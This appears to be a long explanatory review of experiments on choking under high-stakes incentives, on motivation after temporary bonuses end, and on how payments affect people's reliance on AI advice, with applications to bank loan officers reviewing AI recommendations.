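For *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, a 2005 working paper published in a journal in 2009, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues recruited 87 residents of a rural town in late 2002. The participants had 5.6 years of schooling on average, about half owned a bicycle, and none owned a car. Each participant played six games, with local assistants who did not know what the researchers expected to find.

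Every game had a "good" and a "very good" standard. In Simon, for example, a device flashes a sequence of coloured lights and the player repeats it. Repeating six lights counted as good and eight as very good. The researchers randomly assigned people to earn 4, 40 or 400 rupees for a very good performance. A good performance earned half as much, and anything less earned nothing.

The average person in rural India spent 495 rupees a month, so people in the top group could earn most of a month's spending from one game and almost five months' spending from all six. Even at the lowest rate, people could earn 24 rupees from six games, about a day and a half's spending.

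The table shows the share of people who reached the "very good" standard.

| Game | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing nine quarter-circles into a frame | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Simon | 32% | 17% | 3% |
| Recalling the last three digits of a sequence | 43% | 37% | 21% |
| Steering a steel ball past holes in a board | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Throwing balls at a target | 11% | 23% | 7% |
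| Guiding a ball between two rods into a slot | 21% | 20% | 3% |
| **Average** | **26%** | **22%** | **6%** |

Raising the pay from 4 to 40 rupees made little difference overall, but raising it from 40 to 400 cut the share of very good performances from 22% to 6%. The results are similar when "good" performances are included. People in the three groups earned 35%, 37% and 20% of the maximum available to them. The average person in the top group earned about 468 rupees, roughly five times the 88 earned in the middle group, despite performing worse.

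Ariely and colleagues had expected high pay to hurt performance in the games of skill and the packing puzzle, which takes some creativity. They thought it might help with Simon and the digits, which mostly require concentration, but it didn't. The results for single games are less certain than the average across games. The drop in the top group's earnings, compared with those of the other two groups combined, was statistically significant for only three games (packing, Simon and the steel ball). The clearest exception was throwing balls, where the best-paid people earned a slightly larger share of the maximum than the worst-paid.

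The two standards also make some of the differences look larger than they were. In the digits game, the average score fell only from 4.9 out of 14 at the lowest pay to 4.6 at the highest, but the share of people who reached the "very good" standard of six fell by half. With about 29 people in each group, one person just above or below a standard changes a percentage by more than three points. The drop in Simon is harder to dismiss, since the average score fell from 6.5 lights to 5.2.

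### Adding, typing and an audience

The villagers' games were mostly unfamiliar to them, so for a second experiment Ariely and colleagues chose simpler tasks and gave people a practice round. They asked 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do two tasks for four minutes each. In one, students searched grids of 12 numbers for the two that added up to 10. In the other, they pressed the "v" and "n" keys in turn as fast as they could.

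Every student did both tasks at both pay levels. At the lower level, students earned nothing for solving fewer than ten grids, $15 for solving ten, and $1.50 for each further grid, up to $30. The higher level paid ten times as much, so a student could earn $300 in four minutes. The rates for key-pressing were similar, starting at 600 presses. The researchers ran the experiment near the end of the semester, when students tend to be short of money.

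At the higher pay, students did better at key-pressing (p < 0.001) and worse at adding. The drop in adding was statistically significant when measured by the share of possible earnings (p = 0.014) and just missed significance when measured by how many students reached ten grids (p = 0.056). The large sums are unlikely to have made students stop trying, because the same students improved at key-pressing. They seem to have tried harder, which helped with key-pressing because it required only effort. The sample was small, with 24 students.

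The third experiment replaced the large payments with an audience. At the University of Chicago, 39 students solved anagrams for 33 cents per anagram, with one minute for each set of three. In some rounds everyone worked in private. In others, a randomly chosen student stood at the front and worked on an enlarged copy while the rest of the group watched. Students solved an average of 1.16 anagrams per set in private and 0.67 in public (p = 0.003). The audience affected men and women about equally.

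Accountability can also involve an audience, which the Chicago students had, but they did not have to explain anything. In most of the experiments in which accountability made people think harder, participants worked without an audience and expected to explain themselves later. A loan officer whose manager watches her work is in the Chicago students' position. One who will discuss some of her files next week is more like the participants in Tetlock's experiments, and she has time to think before giving her reasons.

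### Attention to a practised skill

The oldest explanation comes from experiments on rodents by Yerkes and Dodson in 1908. The animals had to learn which part of a cage gave electric shocks, and they learned fastest when the shocks were of medium strength. Psychologists generalised this into a rule that performance improves as people become more alert and excited, up to a point, and then gets worse. The rule describes the results from India well, but it doesn't predict where the turning point will be for a given task, so almost any result can fit it after the fact.

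Roy Baumeister proposed a more specific explanation in 1984. People perform practised skills, such as putting a golf ball, mostly without conscious attention. Pressure makes them attend to what they are doing, which disrupts the skill. In three of Baumeister's experiments, people performed worse when they paid more attention to how they were performing. In three others, competition, a cash reward or an audience had a similar effect.

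*Choking Under Pressure* (DeCaro, Thomas et al., 2011) describes an experiment in which Gray (2004) had expert baseball players bat in a simulator. Whenever a tone sounded, the players said whether their bat was moving up or down. Under pressure, their answers became more accurate but they made more batting errors, because they were paying more attention to their swing.

If this explanation is right, pressure should hurt people who are skilled enough to do a task without thinking about it. It should hurt beginners less, because they still have to think about each step.

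### Worry and working memory

The other main explanation is that people under pressure worry about the money or about how badly they are doing. These worries take up working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Performance should therefore fall most on tasks that need a lot of working memory.

Beilock and Carr (2005), in *When High-Powered People Fail*, tested this with modular arithmetic problems. A typical problem is to decide, without paper, whether 62 minus 27 divides evenly by 7. A person has to work out the difference (35) and remember it while dividing. Pressure hurt performance only among people with a large working memory, and only on the problems that demanded the most from it.

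*The effect of pressure on high- and low-working-memory students* (Wang and Shah, 2014) describes a likely reason why the most capable people suffered. People with a large working memory usually do the full calculation, while others tend to estimate, which is less accurate but takes little working memory. Under pressure, some of the first group also switch to estimating and lose their advantage.

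Wang and Shah tested the importance of such shortcuts with 53 children in China, who added three-digit numbers in their heads. The children then chose between two answers that differed in a single digit. On ordinary problems, a child who had worked out only one of the three columns could still do fairly well. There was a one in three chance that this column was where the answers differed, and otherwise the child could guess:

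1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) ≈ 67%

On other problems this shortcut led to the wrong answer. For example, 645 + 757 equals 1,402, but a child who adds only the hundreds digits gets 13 and will pick 1,302.

The children first took the test in a group. The next day, each took it alone with a researcher beside them and a camera behind them, after hearing that American experts would evaluate their results. Under this pressure, children with a large working memory did no better than the others on ordinary problems, but children with a smaller working memory did much worse than the rest on problems where the shortcut failed. People with less working memory may seem immune to pressure only because they have a decent shortcut to rely on.

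Later studies have narrowed down who does worse under pressure. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a replication in which only people with both a large working memory and poor control over their attention did worse. Gimmig, Huguet and colleagues (2006) found that pressure lowered reasoning test scores among people with a large working memory, and attributed the drop to their anxiety.

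### Does being paid differ from being watched?

DeCaro and colleagues suggested that whether pressure makes people think too little or too much about a task depends on the type of pressure. A reward makes people worry about the result, while an audience makes them attend to what they are doing.

To test this, they asked 130 students to sort pictures into two groups, with feedback after each picture. Sometimes a simple rule gave the answer, such as putting every picture with a red symbol in group A. At other times the answer depended on a combination of three features, which people usually learn gradually, without being able to state the rule.

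After a first round, researchers told some students that they could earn $10 by improving their score by 20%. They also told each student that a partner, who did not actually exist, had already improved and would lose the money too if the student failed. In another group, a researcher filmed and watched the students. The reward slowed the learning of simple rules but not of the harder combinations. Being watched slowed only the learning of the combinations. The watched students relied more on explicit rules for the combinations, and students who did this took longer to learn.

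| | Attention to a practised skill | Worry |
|---|---|---|
| **What goes wrong** | People consciously control steps that work better without attention | Thoughts about the result take up working memory |
| **Tasks most at risk** | Golf putts, batting, recognising a familiar pattern | Mental arithmetic, testing a rule, comparing several figures from memory |
| **Type of pressure, according to DeCaro and colleagues** | Being watched | A reward that depends on the result |

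Other results fit this scheme less well. In *Pressure in the spotlight* (Pennanen and Oksama, 2026), 30 students handled four small tasks at once on a computer screen. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that a reward would hurt performance and an audience would not. They found no clear effect of the reward. Students did worse when someone watched them, but this finding came from unplanned analyses. The students' eye movements did not change, so Pennanen and Oksama suspect that being watched disrupted mouse control.

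Money can improve performance even on tasks where an audience harms it. The master's thesis *Investigating Choking Under Pressure in Novice Participants Across Digital and Live Platforms* (Katsumata, 2023) describes a 2011 experiment with experienced field hockey players. They played worse in front of their peers and a camera, but better when they could earn money. With both the audience and the money, they did not choke.

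### Attempts to repeat the results

The closest replication of the MIT adding task comes from Chile. Macera (2024), in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses to high-powered incentives*, gave 293 students the same kind of grids and offered them almost the same payments. At the higher rate, a student could earn nearly $300 in four minutes, about what a research assistant earned in a month of part-time work.

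Macera also tested whether employers could prevent choking through ordinary hiring and training. Most of the students had answered a general advertisement and knew nothing about the task in advance. Some of them could practise for up to 20 minutes, and the rest had only a four-minute trial. Another group had answered an advertisement with the question "Are you fast at adding up numbers?" and then read a description of the task. Every student worked at both pay rates, in random order.

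| Group | Students | Grids solved, lower pay | Grids solved, higher pay | Change | Share who did worse at higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 144 | 6.18 | 5.82 | −6% | 50% |
| Chose the task | 84 | 7.43 | 8.30 | +12% | 33% |
| Practised | 65 | 6.26 | 6.79 | +9% | 31% |

The unprepared students did slightly worse at the higher rate, as at MIT, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), even though the group was six times as large as the one at MIT. The other two groups both improved significantly. Large bonuses may therefore carry little risk of worsening performance at a firm that hires people who like the work and then trains them.

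Macera points out that although the average change in the unprepared group was small, many individual changes were large. About 40% of these students solved more grids at the higher rate, by an average of 2.7, while 50% solved fewer, by an average of 2.9. Some people may do better under pressure and others worse, but luck could also produce much of this pattern. A student who gets easy grids in one round and hard ones in the next will seem to have reacted to the pay. Comparing two rounds at the same pay would show how much scores vary by chance.

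Some of the differences between rounds could also come from students giving up rather than choking. Only 16% of the unprepared students reached ten grids at the lower rate, and 13% did at the higher rate, so most earned nothing from the task either way. A student who had solved four grids with a minute left had no financial reason to continue. Macera's additional analyses offer some support for this explanation, since students who had chosen the task kept working closer to the end of the four minutes when the pay was higher.

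The benefit of practice does not necessarily contradict Baumeister's view that practised skills are the most vulnerable, because 20 minutes is too short to make adding automatic. It may be long enough to reduce how much a person has to keep in mind, so that worry does less damage. In an earlier experiment by Beilock and colleagues, which DeCaro and colleagues describe, pressure hurt people's performance on demanding arithmetic problems but not on problems they had practised so often that they could remember the answers.

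In a thesis, Katsumata tried and failed to produce choking on two tasks where earlier experiments had found it, modular arithmetic and golf putting. The pressure came from money, recordings and, at least in the arithmetic task, a supposed teammate. The 144 people who did arithmetic online were no less accurate under pressure, and the 109 who putted in person improved. Most of the online participants said they felt pressure, but only 43% believed that the teammate, the recording and the other elements were real. Their disbelief may explain the failure, though people who believed in these elements were no more likely to choke.

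Katsumata also tested whether choking is a stable trait by checking whether people whose accuracy dropped more on the odd-numbered problems also dropped more on the even-numbered ones. The correlation was only 0.22, so an employer trying to screen out people who choke would need a much better test.

Recent work suggests that laboratory pressure is often too weak. *An experimental paradigm to manipulate physiological arousal using consecutive successes* (2025) introduced experiments in which people aimed for ten successes in a row, and their hearts beat faster as they got closer. *Fragile streak goals elicit multimodal pressure responses and late-stage performance decline* (2026), one attempt to apply stronger pressure, reports that performance fell late in such streaks. The loan officer's threshold bonus could create a similar situation near the end of the month.

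### Exams and professional sport

Outside the laboratory, people face much larger stakes, such as a university place or a championship. Macera describes two studies of exams. In one, Schlosser, Neeman and Attali (2019) studied people who had taken the GRE, a test for admission to graduate schools, and then volunteered to repeat part of it for research, with nothing to gain from a good score. About a quarter did better the second time. They may have choked on the real exam, but they may also have benefited from practice or had a bad day the first time. The other three-quarters did no better, though some of them may not have tried very hard the second time.

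Azmat, Calsamiglia and Iriberri (2016) studied tests whose importance for students' grades varied at random. Girls did better than boys on average, but their lead shrank when a test counted for more. Because the stakes varied at random, they probably caused the change. The girls may have done worse under pressure, but the gap could also have shrunk because boys who made little effort on minor tests worked harder on important ones.

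The evidence that professional athletes choke over money is weaker than is often assumed. *Understanding team collapse via probabilistic graphical models* (2024) describes Dohmen's (2008) study of football penalties, in which players were more likely to choke at home, but not when more was at stake. This would fit DeCaro and colleagues' distinction, since kicking a ball is a practised skill and a home crowd is an audience. However, home and away matches also differ in other ways, including what people expect of the players.

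Two studies of professional darts found little or no loss of performance at the important moments of a match. *Analysing a built-in advantage in asymmetric darts contests using causal machine learning* (2020) suggests that people who choke easily may never become professionals. If so, studies of professionals understate how much large stakes would hurt a randomly chosen person's performance. They may still be a good guide to other professionals who had to perform under pressure to get their jobs.

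Another difficulty is that athletes can hold back effort. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) reports that the stronger player in a match does worse when the winner will face a strong opponent in the next round. Pressure is one possible reason. But a player who expects to lose the next match also has less to gain from winning this one, and so less reason to try. Researchers can't separate these two explanations using match results alone.

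### Why the Nairobi students did not choke

The stakes in India and Nairobi were similar, so the size of the bonus can't explain why the results differ. Enke and colleagues point to the tasks. In Nairobi they tested established biases, while the villagers in India played games of memory, skill and creativity.

People can choke only on tasks they are able to do. Most of the Nairobi students didn't know how to solve the abstract problems, so pressure could hardly make them do much worse. But the villagers could often repeat six lights or pack the frame when the pay was modest.

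Time probably mattered as well. The villagers had a time limit or a fixed number of attempts, and the MIT and Chicago students worked against the clock. The Nairobi students had more time than they used, so a student who lost her train of thought could start again. They also spent longer on each question when the bonus was large. Pennanen and Oksama note that such extra effort can hide a loss of attention. In Katsumata's arithmetic experiment, too, people who slowed down under pressure tended to become more accurate. The explanation is plausible but untested here. Giving people the same problems with and without a time limit, at both rates of pay, would be a fairly direct test.

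The Nairobi students clearly improved on only one task, the bat-and-ball problem, which also fits this explanation. Checking the answer takes one short sum, which a worried person can still do.

### Choking when judging AI advice

Reviewing an AI system's recommendation has some of the features that make choking more likely. A loan officer may have to remember the stated income while she looks through payslips and debts. Worrying about a bonus could make her lose track, and if she has a queue of files to finish that day, she can't easily start again. An experienced officer may also recognise a suspicious application by its overall resemblance to earlier ones, which is closer to the kind of judgment that suffered when people were watched in DeCaro and colleagues' experiment.

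The bank controls much of this. If the screen shows the payslips next to the stated income, the officer has less to remember. Officers have also usually chosen their job and practised it for far longer than Macera's students. Few banks would pay a month's salary for one correct decision, and an ordinary bonus of a few dollars per file is more likely to go unnoticed than to cause choking. The larger risk is a threshold bonus that depends on the last few files of the month.

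Paying the bonus later might reduce the pressure. Carpenter (2019), in *Advanced Counter-Biasing*, reports an experiment in which present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to later rewards, counteracted choking at high stakes. However, Macera cites a 2015 study of loan officers in which delayed pay weakened the benefit of large incentives for their risk assessments.

An officer who does choke may also be hard to spot. In the arithmetic experiments, people who could no longer manage the full calculation estimated instead, and an officer with an AI system can fall back on accepting its recommendation. Her overall accuracy may look normal because she will make mistakes only on files where the system is wrong. The Chinese children's shortcut similarly failed only on certain problems.

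## What happens to effort when payment stops

A bank might pay its loan officers extra for careful decisions for three months, then go back to salaries alone. If money is all that matters, the officers' effort should return to its original level. Many psychologists expect it to fall below that level, because the bonus may have crowded out the officers' interest in the work itself.

Crowding out is hard to see while people are still earning money, because the pay may raise effort by more than the loss of interest lowers it. Tiny payments that backfire immediately are a possible exception. Researchers therefore usually run two sessions of an enjoyable task, such as solving puzzles. In the first, one randomly chosen group unexpectedly earns money, say $1 per puzzle, and the other earns nothing. In the second, nobody earns anything. If the previously paid group now does less than the other group,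 researchers take this as evidence of crowding out.

Psychologists have two main explanations for a drop in effort after payment stops. Cognitive evaluation theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people like to feel they act by their own choice, and that rewards make them feel controlled. The overjustification account holds that people infer their motives from their behaviour. A loan officer who was paid $2 for each file she checked may conclude that she only did it for the money. Both accounts predict a lasting drop in effort after the pay ends, and a larger drop after larger payments.

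### One set of studies, two conclusions

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. They grouped rewards by what people had to do to earn them, and looked at whether people later chose to do the task and how interesting they said it was. The effects in the table are in the same units as Cohen's d, and a negative number means the rewarded group did less of the task or reported less interest.

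| Reward for | Effect on choosing the task later | Effect on reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Completing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Doing it well | −0.28 | Not significant |

These effects are fairly small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.28 means that a random person from the unrewarded group would do more of the task than a random person from the rewarded group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if rewards had no effect. For −0.40, the figure is 61%. Rewards for doing well, which most resemble a bonus for good lending decisions, had the smallest effect. Positive feedback made people more likely to choose the task, so an officer who hears that her checking was good may become more interested in doing it.

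In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce reviewed the same line of research and concluded that rewards did not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. According to Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), Cameron and Pierce told teachers that they had no reason to resist incentive systems, and recommended abandoning cognitive evaluation theory. Cameron, Pierce and Robert Eisenberger then responded to Deci and colleagues' 1999 review with two new meta-analyses. In *The undermining effect is a reality after all* (1999), Deci and colleagues replied that, in one of these, the three had confused having control over a result with feeling that one's actions are one's own. Cameron, Banko and Pierce later published another meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*.

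Some of the disagreement is about which studies belong in the average. Deci and colleagues included a task only if people rated it at or above the midpoint on a scale of how interesting and enjoyable it was. This makes sense for testing the theory, since people can't lose an interest they never had, but an average that also included dull tasks would probably show a smaller effect. A manager who doesn't know whether her staff enjoy their work might find that broader average more useful.

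The original experiments also have weaknesses that no meta-analysis can fix. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, nearly all of them used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, and many participants were young children. One of the two founding studies recruited nursery-school children who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity. Another early experiment, in which students wrote newspaper headlines, had only eight participants.

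Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do monetary incentives undermine performance on intrinsically enjoyable tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 tests, with a typical sample of 15 people. None of the tests reported time spent, output and speed together. Spending less time on a task can look like lost interest, but someone who solves eight puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 25 has also become more productive.

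In *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, an interview with Madrian, Esteves-Sorenson describes her experiment, in which people volunteered to taste and rate cookies without knowing that they were in a study. Some unexpectedly earned 75 cents per cookie in the first session, and they rated 62% more cookies than the unpaid group. After the pay stopped, they still rated slightly more cookies than the unpaid group, and did so faster, but their ratings seemed sloppier, perhaps because they resented losing the money. The evidence for this is only suggestive, but a bank could face the same problem. An officer could process as many files as before while reading them less carefully, and a count of completed files would not reveal the difference.

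### A dip that lasted about 90 seconds

Most of the older experiments measured behaviour only immediately after the pay ended, so they could not distinguish a lasting loss of interest from a short break. *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement* (Goswami, 2016), a doctoral thesis that led to a 2017 article with Oleg Urminsky, followed people for longer. Participants chose 30 times between solving a maths problem, similar to the one in the MIT experiment on large bonuses, and watching an entertaining advertisement. Each took up to 30 seconds. After eight unpaid choices, some people could earn 5 cents for each correct answer over the next ten. The last 12 choices were unpaid for everyone.

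In the first experiment, with 77 people, those who could earn money chose maths 88% of the time, against 61% in the group that never could. After the pay ended, the two groups chose maths about equally often over the 12 final choices (66% and 65%). On the first of those choices, 53% of the group that had been able to earn money chose maths, compared with 72% of the other group, so an experiment that measured only that choice would have found crowding out.

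Goswami then pooled data from 1,098 people across ten experiments. The dip appeared again and lasted roughly three choices, or 90 seconds. Afterwards, people who had earned money chose maths slightly more often than they had at the start, and they reported slightly more interest in it than the group that had never earned any.

Goswami attributes the dip to people putting off leisure while the maths paid, then catching up on it. Another experiment tested this by giving people 90 seconds of unrelated activity after the pay ended. The dip disappeared when the activity was easy, such as matching logos to brand names. It persisted when people also had to choose which products or topics to work on, even though choosing should have restored some of the autonomy they had lost according to cognitive evaluation theory.

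Payment size also had the opposite effect from what both theories predict. The next table comes from an experiment with 235 people.

| Pay per correct answer in the middle round | Chose maths immediately after pay ended | Chose maths over all 12 final choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 53% |
| 1 cent | 45% | 52% |
| 5 cents | 45% | 60% |
| 50 cents | 63% | 74% |

Participants offered 5 cents and those offered 50 cents both chose maths 89% of the time while it paid, so tiredness or practice can't easily explain why the two groups behaved differently afterwards. But the 50-cent group also knew that earlier participants had earned only 5 cents, so they may have responded partly to an offer that seemed generous. A bonus that staff take for granted might not have the same effect.

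These experiments are much larger than most earlier ones, and they show that a drop immediately after payment ends is poor evidence of lasting crowding out. They can't show what happens over a working week, because the final 12 choices took only about six minutes. Goswami also cites field studies that measured behaviour days to months after temporary rewards ended, including rewards for giving up smoking. These found either no lasting effect or a modest improvement, though few people quit smoking because they enjoy quitting, so in that case there may be little enjoyment for a reward to crowd out.

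### A bonus hour at a street festival

In *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, Huffman and Bognanno (2018) ran the standard test on people doing a real job. A start-up hired 39 workers at $18 an hour to persuade visitors at a street festival to register for a mobile payment service by text message. At one o'clock, researchers told 20 of them they would earn an extra $5 per sign-up for the next hour only. The other 19 worked at the far end of the festival and heard nothing about a bonus.

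The table shows average sign-ups per worker, calculated from the changes that Huffman and Bognanno report. The figures for two to three o'clock are doubled because half of each group was on a break at any time during that hour.

| Time | Wage only | Bonus from 1:00 to 2:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45–1:00 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 1:00–2:00 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 2:00–3:00 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3:00–4:00 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 4:00–5:00 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

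The bonus group got far more sign-ups than the other group while the bonus lasted, and far fewer in the last two hours. From one o'clock onwards, without the doubling, the bonus group averaged 9.2 sign-ups per worker and the other group 8.5. The start-up's extra $33.50 per worker therefore bought less than one additional sign-up, though this comparison slightly understates the bonus's effect because that group had started the day behind.

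Goswami's explanation doesn't fit this pattern. People catching up on leisure should have slowed down immediately and then recovered, especially after a 30-minute rest, but these workers slowed down most after the rest. They had worked harder earlier, but in a survey afterwards they reported no more fatigue than the other group, which counts against tiredness as the cause. They had also known from the start that the bonus would last only an hour, so its end should not have disappointed them.

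The experiment was small, and the two groups worked on different blocks. Huffman and Bognanno accounted for the groups' different starting levels, but if visitors at one end of the festival became harder to persuade during the afternoon, this would look like crowding out. They consider this unlikely because about 60,000 people attended and the businesses were similar along the whole street.

Macera reports that 53% of workers said they enjoyed the task less after the bonus ended, while 35% said they enjoyed it more. Only 20 people had received the bonus, so these percentages represent at most about ten and seven people. In an exploratory analysis, sign-ups fell especially sharply among workers who scored high on conscientiousness. If this holds elsewhere, a temporary bonus could do the most harm to the officers who were already checking carefully.

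Huffman and Bognanno also define crowding out more broadly than a loss of enjoyment. Few people would hand out cards at a festival for fun, but they might work hard because they think an employee should. A bonus can lead them to think that nobody expects hard work without one. The same could happen to a loan officer who finds checking files tedious but regards it as part of doing her job properly. The festival workers' direct employer never saw the sign-up figures, so it depended on this kind of motive, much as a bank does when it can't tell whether an officer read a file before clicking "accept".

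### Quality, and work done alone after using AI

Pay and interest also seem to affect different aspects of work. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford found that pay better predicted how much people produced, while interest in the task better predicted how well they did it. This doesn't prove that interest causes good work, because people also tend to enjoy what they are good at. But if interest does improve quality, losing it would hurt the bank, which needs the loan officer to notice what its system misses.

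Using AI may itself reduce this interest, whatever the pay. Holstein and colleagues cite experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which working with generative AI improved people's performance but reduced their intrinsic motivation when they went on to do the next task alone. This differs from the usual crowding out because the AI's help ended rather than a payment. One possible reason for the effect is that unaided work feels tedious after the AI has done the hard part.

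A loan officer makes a similar switch many times a day, when she accepts a series of recommendations that need little thought and then reaches a file she ought to work through herself. If Wu and colleagues' result applies to her, she will feel least like making the effort at that point. However, their participants produced work with the AI and then did a separate task without it, while she is checking the AI's answers. Whether checking also lowers motivation would have to be tested separately.

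### What this means for a bonus for checking

How long a drop lasts matters more to the bank than whether one occurs. Suppose officers check 40% of files carefully, a four-week bonus raises this to 70%, and the share then falls to 30% and stays there. The bank gains 30 percentage points a week for four weeks and then loses 10 points a week, so the losses cancel the gain 12 weeks after the bonus ends. If the share instead returns to 40% within a few days, as Goswami's results might suggest, the bank keeps nearly all of the gain. But it would still have to keep paying the bonus to keep officers checking 70% of files.

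Even a short dip in effort can do harm when people check a machine's work. If an officer rests by accepting the next 20 recommendations unread, and the system is right 90% of the time, she will let through about two errors. Goswami's experiment suggests that an easy task away from the files could give her that rest instead when a bonus period ends.

A bonus that applies only to some files could cause small dips in effort throughout the day. In *The differential effects of reward prospect and reward reception* (2024), people did a quick-response task in which some rounds offered a reward. Those who knew beforehand which rounds paid responded more slowly in an unpaid round that followed a rewarded one. Those who had no advance notice and learned only that they had earned a reward did not slow down in this way. The bank could therefore select the bonus files at random and wait until later to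 tell the officers which ones counted.

Before relying on a temporary bonus, the bank could offer it to a random half of its officers and follow both halves for several months after it ends. It would need to measure how many of the system's errors the officers catch, because the cookie tasters kept up their speed after the pay stopped, but their ratings apparently got worse.

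## Paying for correct answers when AI advice is available

Under Holstein and colleagues' rule, people who earn more for a right answer should be less willing to accept advice that is worse than their own judgment. Several experiments have tested this by paying people for accuracy while an AI system offered them answers. In some, the pay made people rely less on wrong advice. In others it made no difference, and in one large experiment it made people rely on an algorithm more.

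### Fifty cents for a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their cost-benefit account of overreliance by having 114 people solve large mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. An AI system suggested an exit and was wrong for 4 of the 16 mazes. People earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

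People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correct answer was worth 50 cents. This was a large bonus for the setting, since solving all eight mazes at this higher rate would have earned someone $4, as much as the base pay for the 20-minute session.

Half of the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the line instead of solving the maze. The highlighting reduced overreliance more than the extra 49 cents did (estimated effects of 2.47 and 0.93 in the statistical models).

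Every participant worked at both pay rates, which probably made the difference hard to ignore. The researchers chose this design because people judge a payment against a reference point, so participants who had only ever earned 50 cents might have reacted less. Both predictions in this experiment concerned wrong AI suggestions, but people may also have rejected more of the right ones.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

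The maze solvers had to choose an exit, but in ordinary life people can often decline to answer. A loan officer who is unsure about a file, for example, can usually refer it to a senior colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer in five experiments with 3,132 participants.

Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

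In the first two experiments, nobody earned money for being right. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other. When people could ask the AI for advice, these figures fell to 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments added stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 2, people read about the payments once, at the start. In Study 3, they saw a reminder with every question. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically. Wrong answers make up the remainder in the table.

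| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"I don't know"** | | | | |
| Study 2 (812 people) | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| **Correct** | | | | |
| Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Stakes made people with AI more accurate in all three studies, but they remained much less accurate than people without AI. In Study 3, stakes raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%, about a third of the way to the 27% achieved by people with stakes and no AI. Stakes closed less of the gap in "I don't know" answers, which rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% for people with stakes and no AI.

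People also asked for less advice when they had money at stake. In Study 3, they asked for it on about 4.53 of the six questions on average, down from 5.27. This drop of 0.74 requests per person nearly equals the combined increase in correct answers (about 0.33) and "I don't know" answers (about 0.37). The match is almost as close in Study 2, where people made 0.50 fewer requests and gave 0.44 more correct answers and 0.02 more "I don't know" answers. These group averages fit the explanation that people did better on the same questions for which they skipped the advice, but they don't prove it.

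Asking for advice less often can't fully explain the rise in accuracy, though. In Study 4 everyone saw the advice, and accuracy rose by about as much, so some people must have read the AI's answer and rejected it.

The researchers did not record whether participants with AI looked up answers elsewhere. People without AI had the same reason to search the web, but stakes did not make them more accurate in Studies 3 and 4.

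### When it pays to say "I don't know"

The payment rule itself may explain why stakes produced so few "I don't know" answers. Suppose a person thinks that her answer has a chance p of being right. On average, giving it earns her

10p − 10(1 − p) cents

This is more than the zero she gets for "I don't know" whenever p is above 50%. Only Study 2 asked about confidence. In that study, people with stakes and no AI rated their confidence at 38 out of 100 on average, while people with stakes and AI rated theirs at 74. If these ratings roughly match people's own estimates of their chance of being right, those without AI should often have declined to answer, and those with AI were following their incentives when they answered nearly everything.

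They wrongly thought they were probably right. In Study 3, excluding "I don't know" responses, only about 17% of answers from people with AI and stakes were correct, compared with about 46% from people with stakes but no AI. Under the payment rule, the average person with AI would have lost 36 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it 3 cents.

Raising both the gain and the loss to $1 would not change the 50% threshold, though it might persuade people to think harder about whether to trust the AI. A heavier penalty for errors would change it. If g is the gain and l is the loss, a person should answer only if

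p > l / (g + l)

If she gains 10 cents for a correct answer and loses 30 cents for an error, she should be at least 75% sure before answering. A bank that wants its officers to refer doubtful files more often could therefore penalise errors more heavily than it rewards correct decisions. But an officer who is 95% sure of a wrong recommendation would still accept it.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to rely on their own judgment, not their capacity to do so. The drop in requests for advice supports this. The confidence ratings suggest a further problem in Kennedy's second category, errors people can make even when they try hard, because people who trust a wrong answer have little reason to look for a better one.

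### Why advice that is always wrong can mislead researchers

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used wrong AI advice, so every acceptance was an error. If an AI is usually right, following it is sensible, and researchers can't easily tell a careless person from an efficient one.

The drawback of using only wrong advice in an experiment is that every rejection looks like good judgment. Suppose a bonus makes a loan officer suspicious of the bank's AI system, and she rejects a fifth of its recommendations at random. If the system is always wrong, she rejects 20 bad recommendations in every 100 and no good ones. If it is right 90% of the time, she rejects about 2 bad recommendations and 18 good ones. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but it would look like an improvement in an experiment that used only wrong advice. This can happen in practice. Holstein and colleagues found that a bonus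 for working alone also reduced reliance where the AI was better than people.

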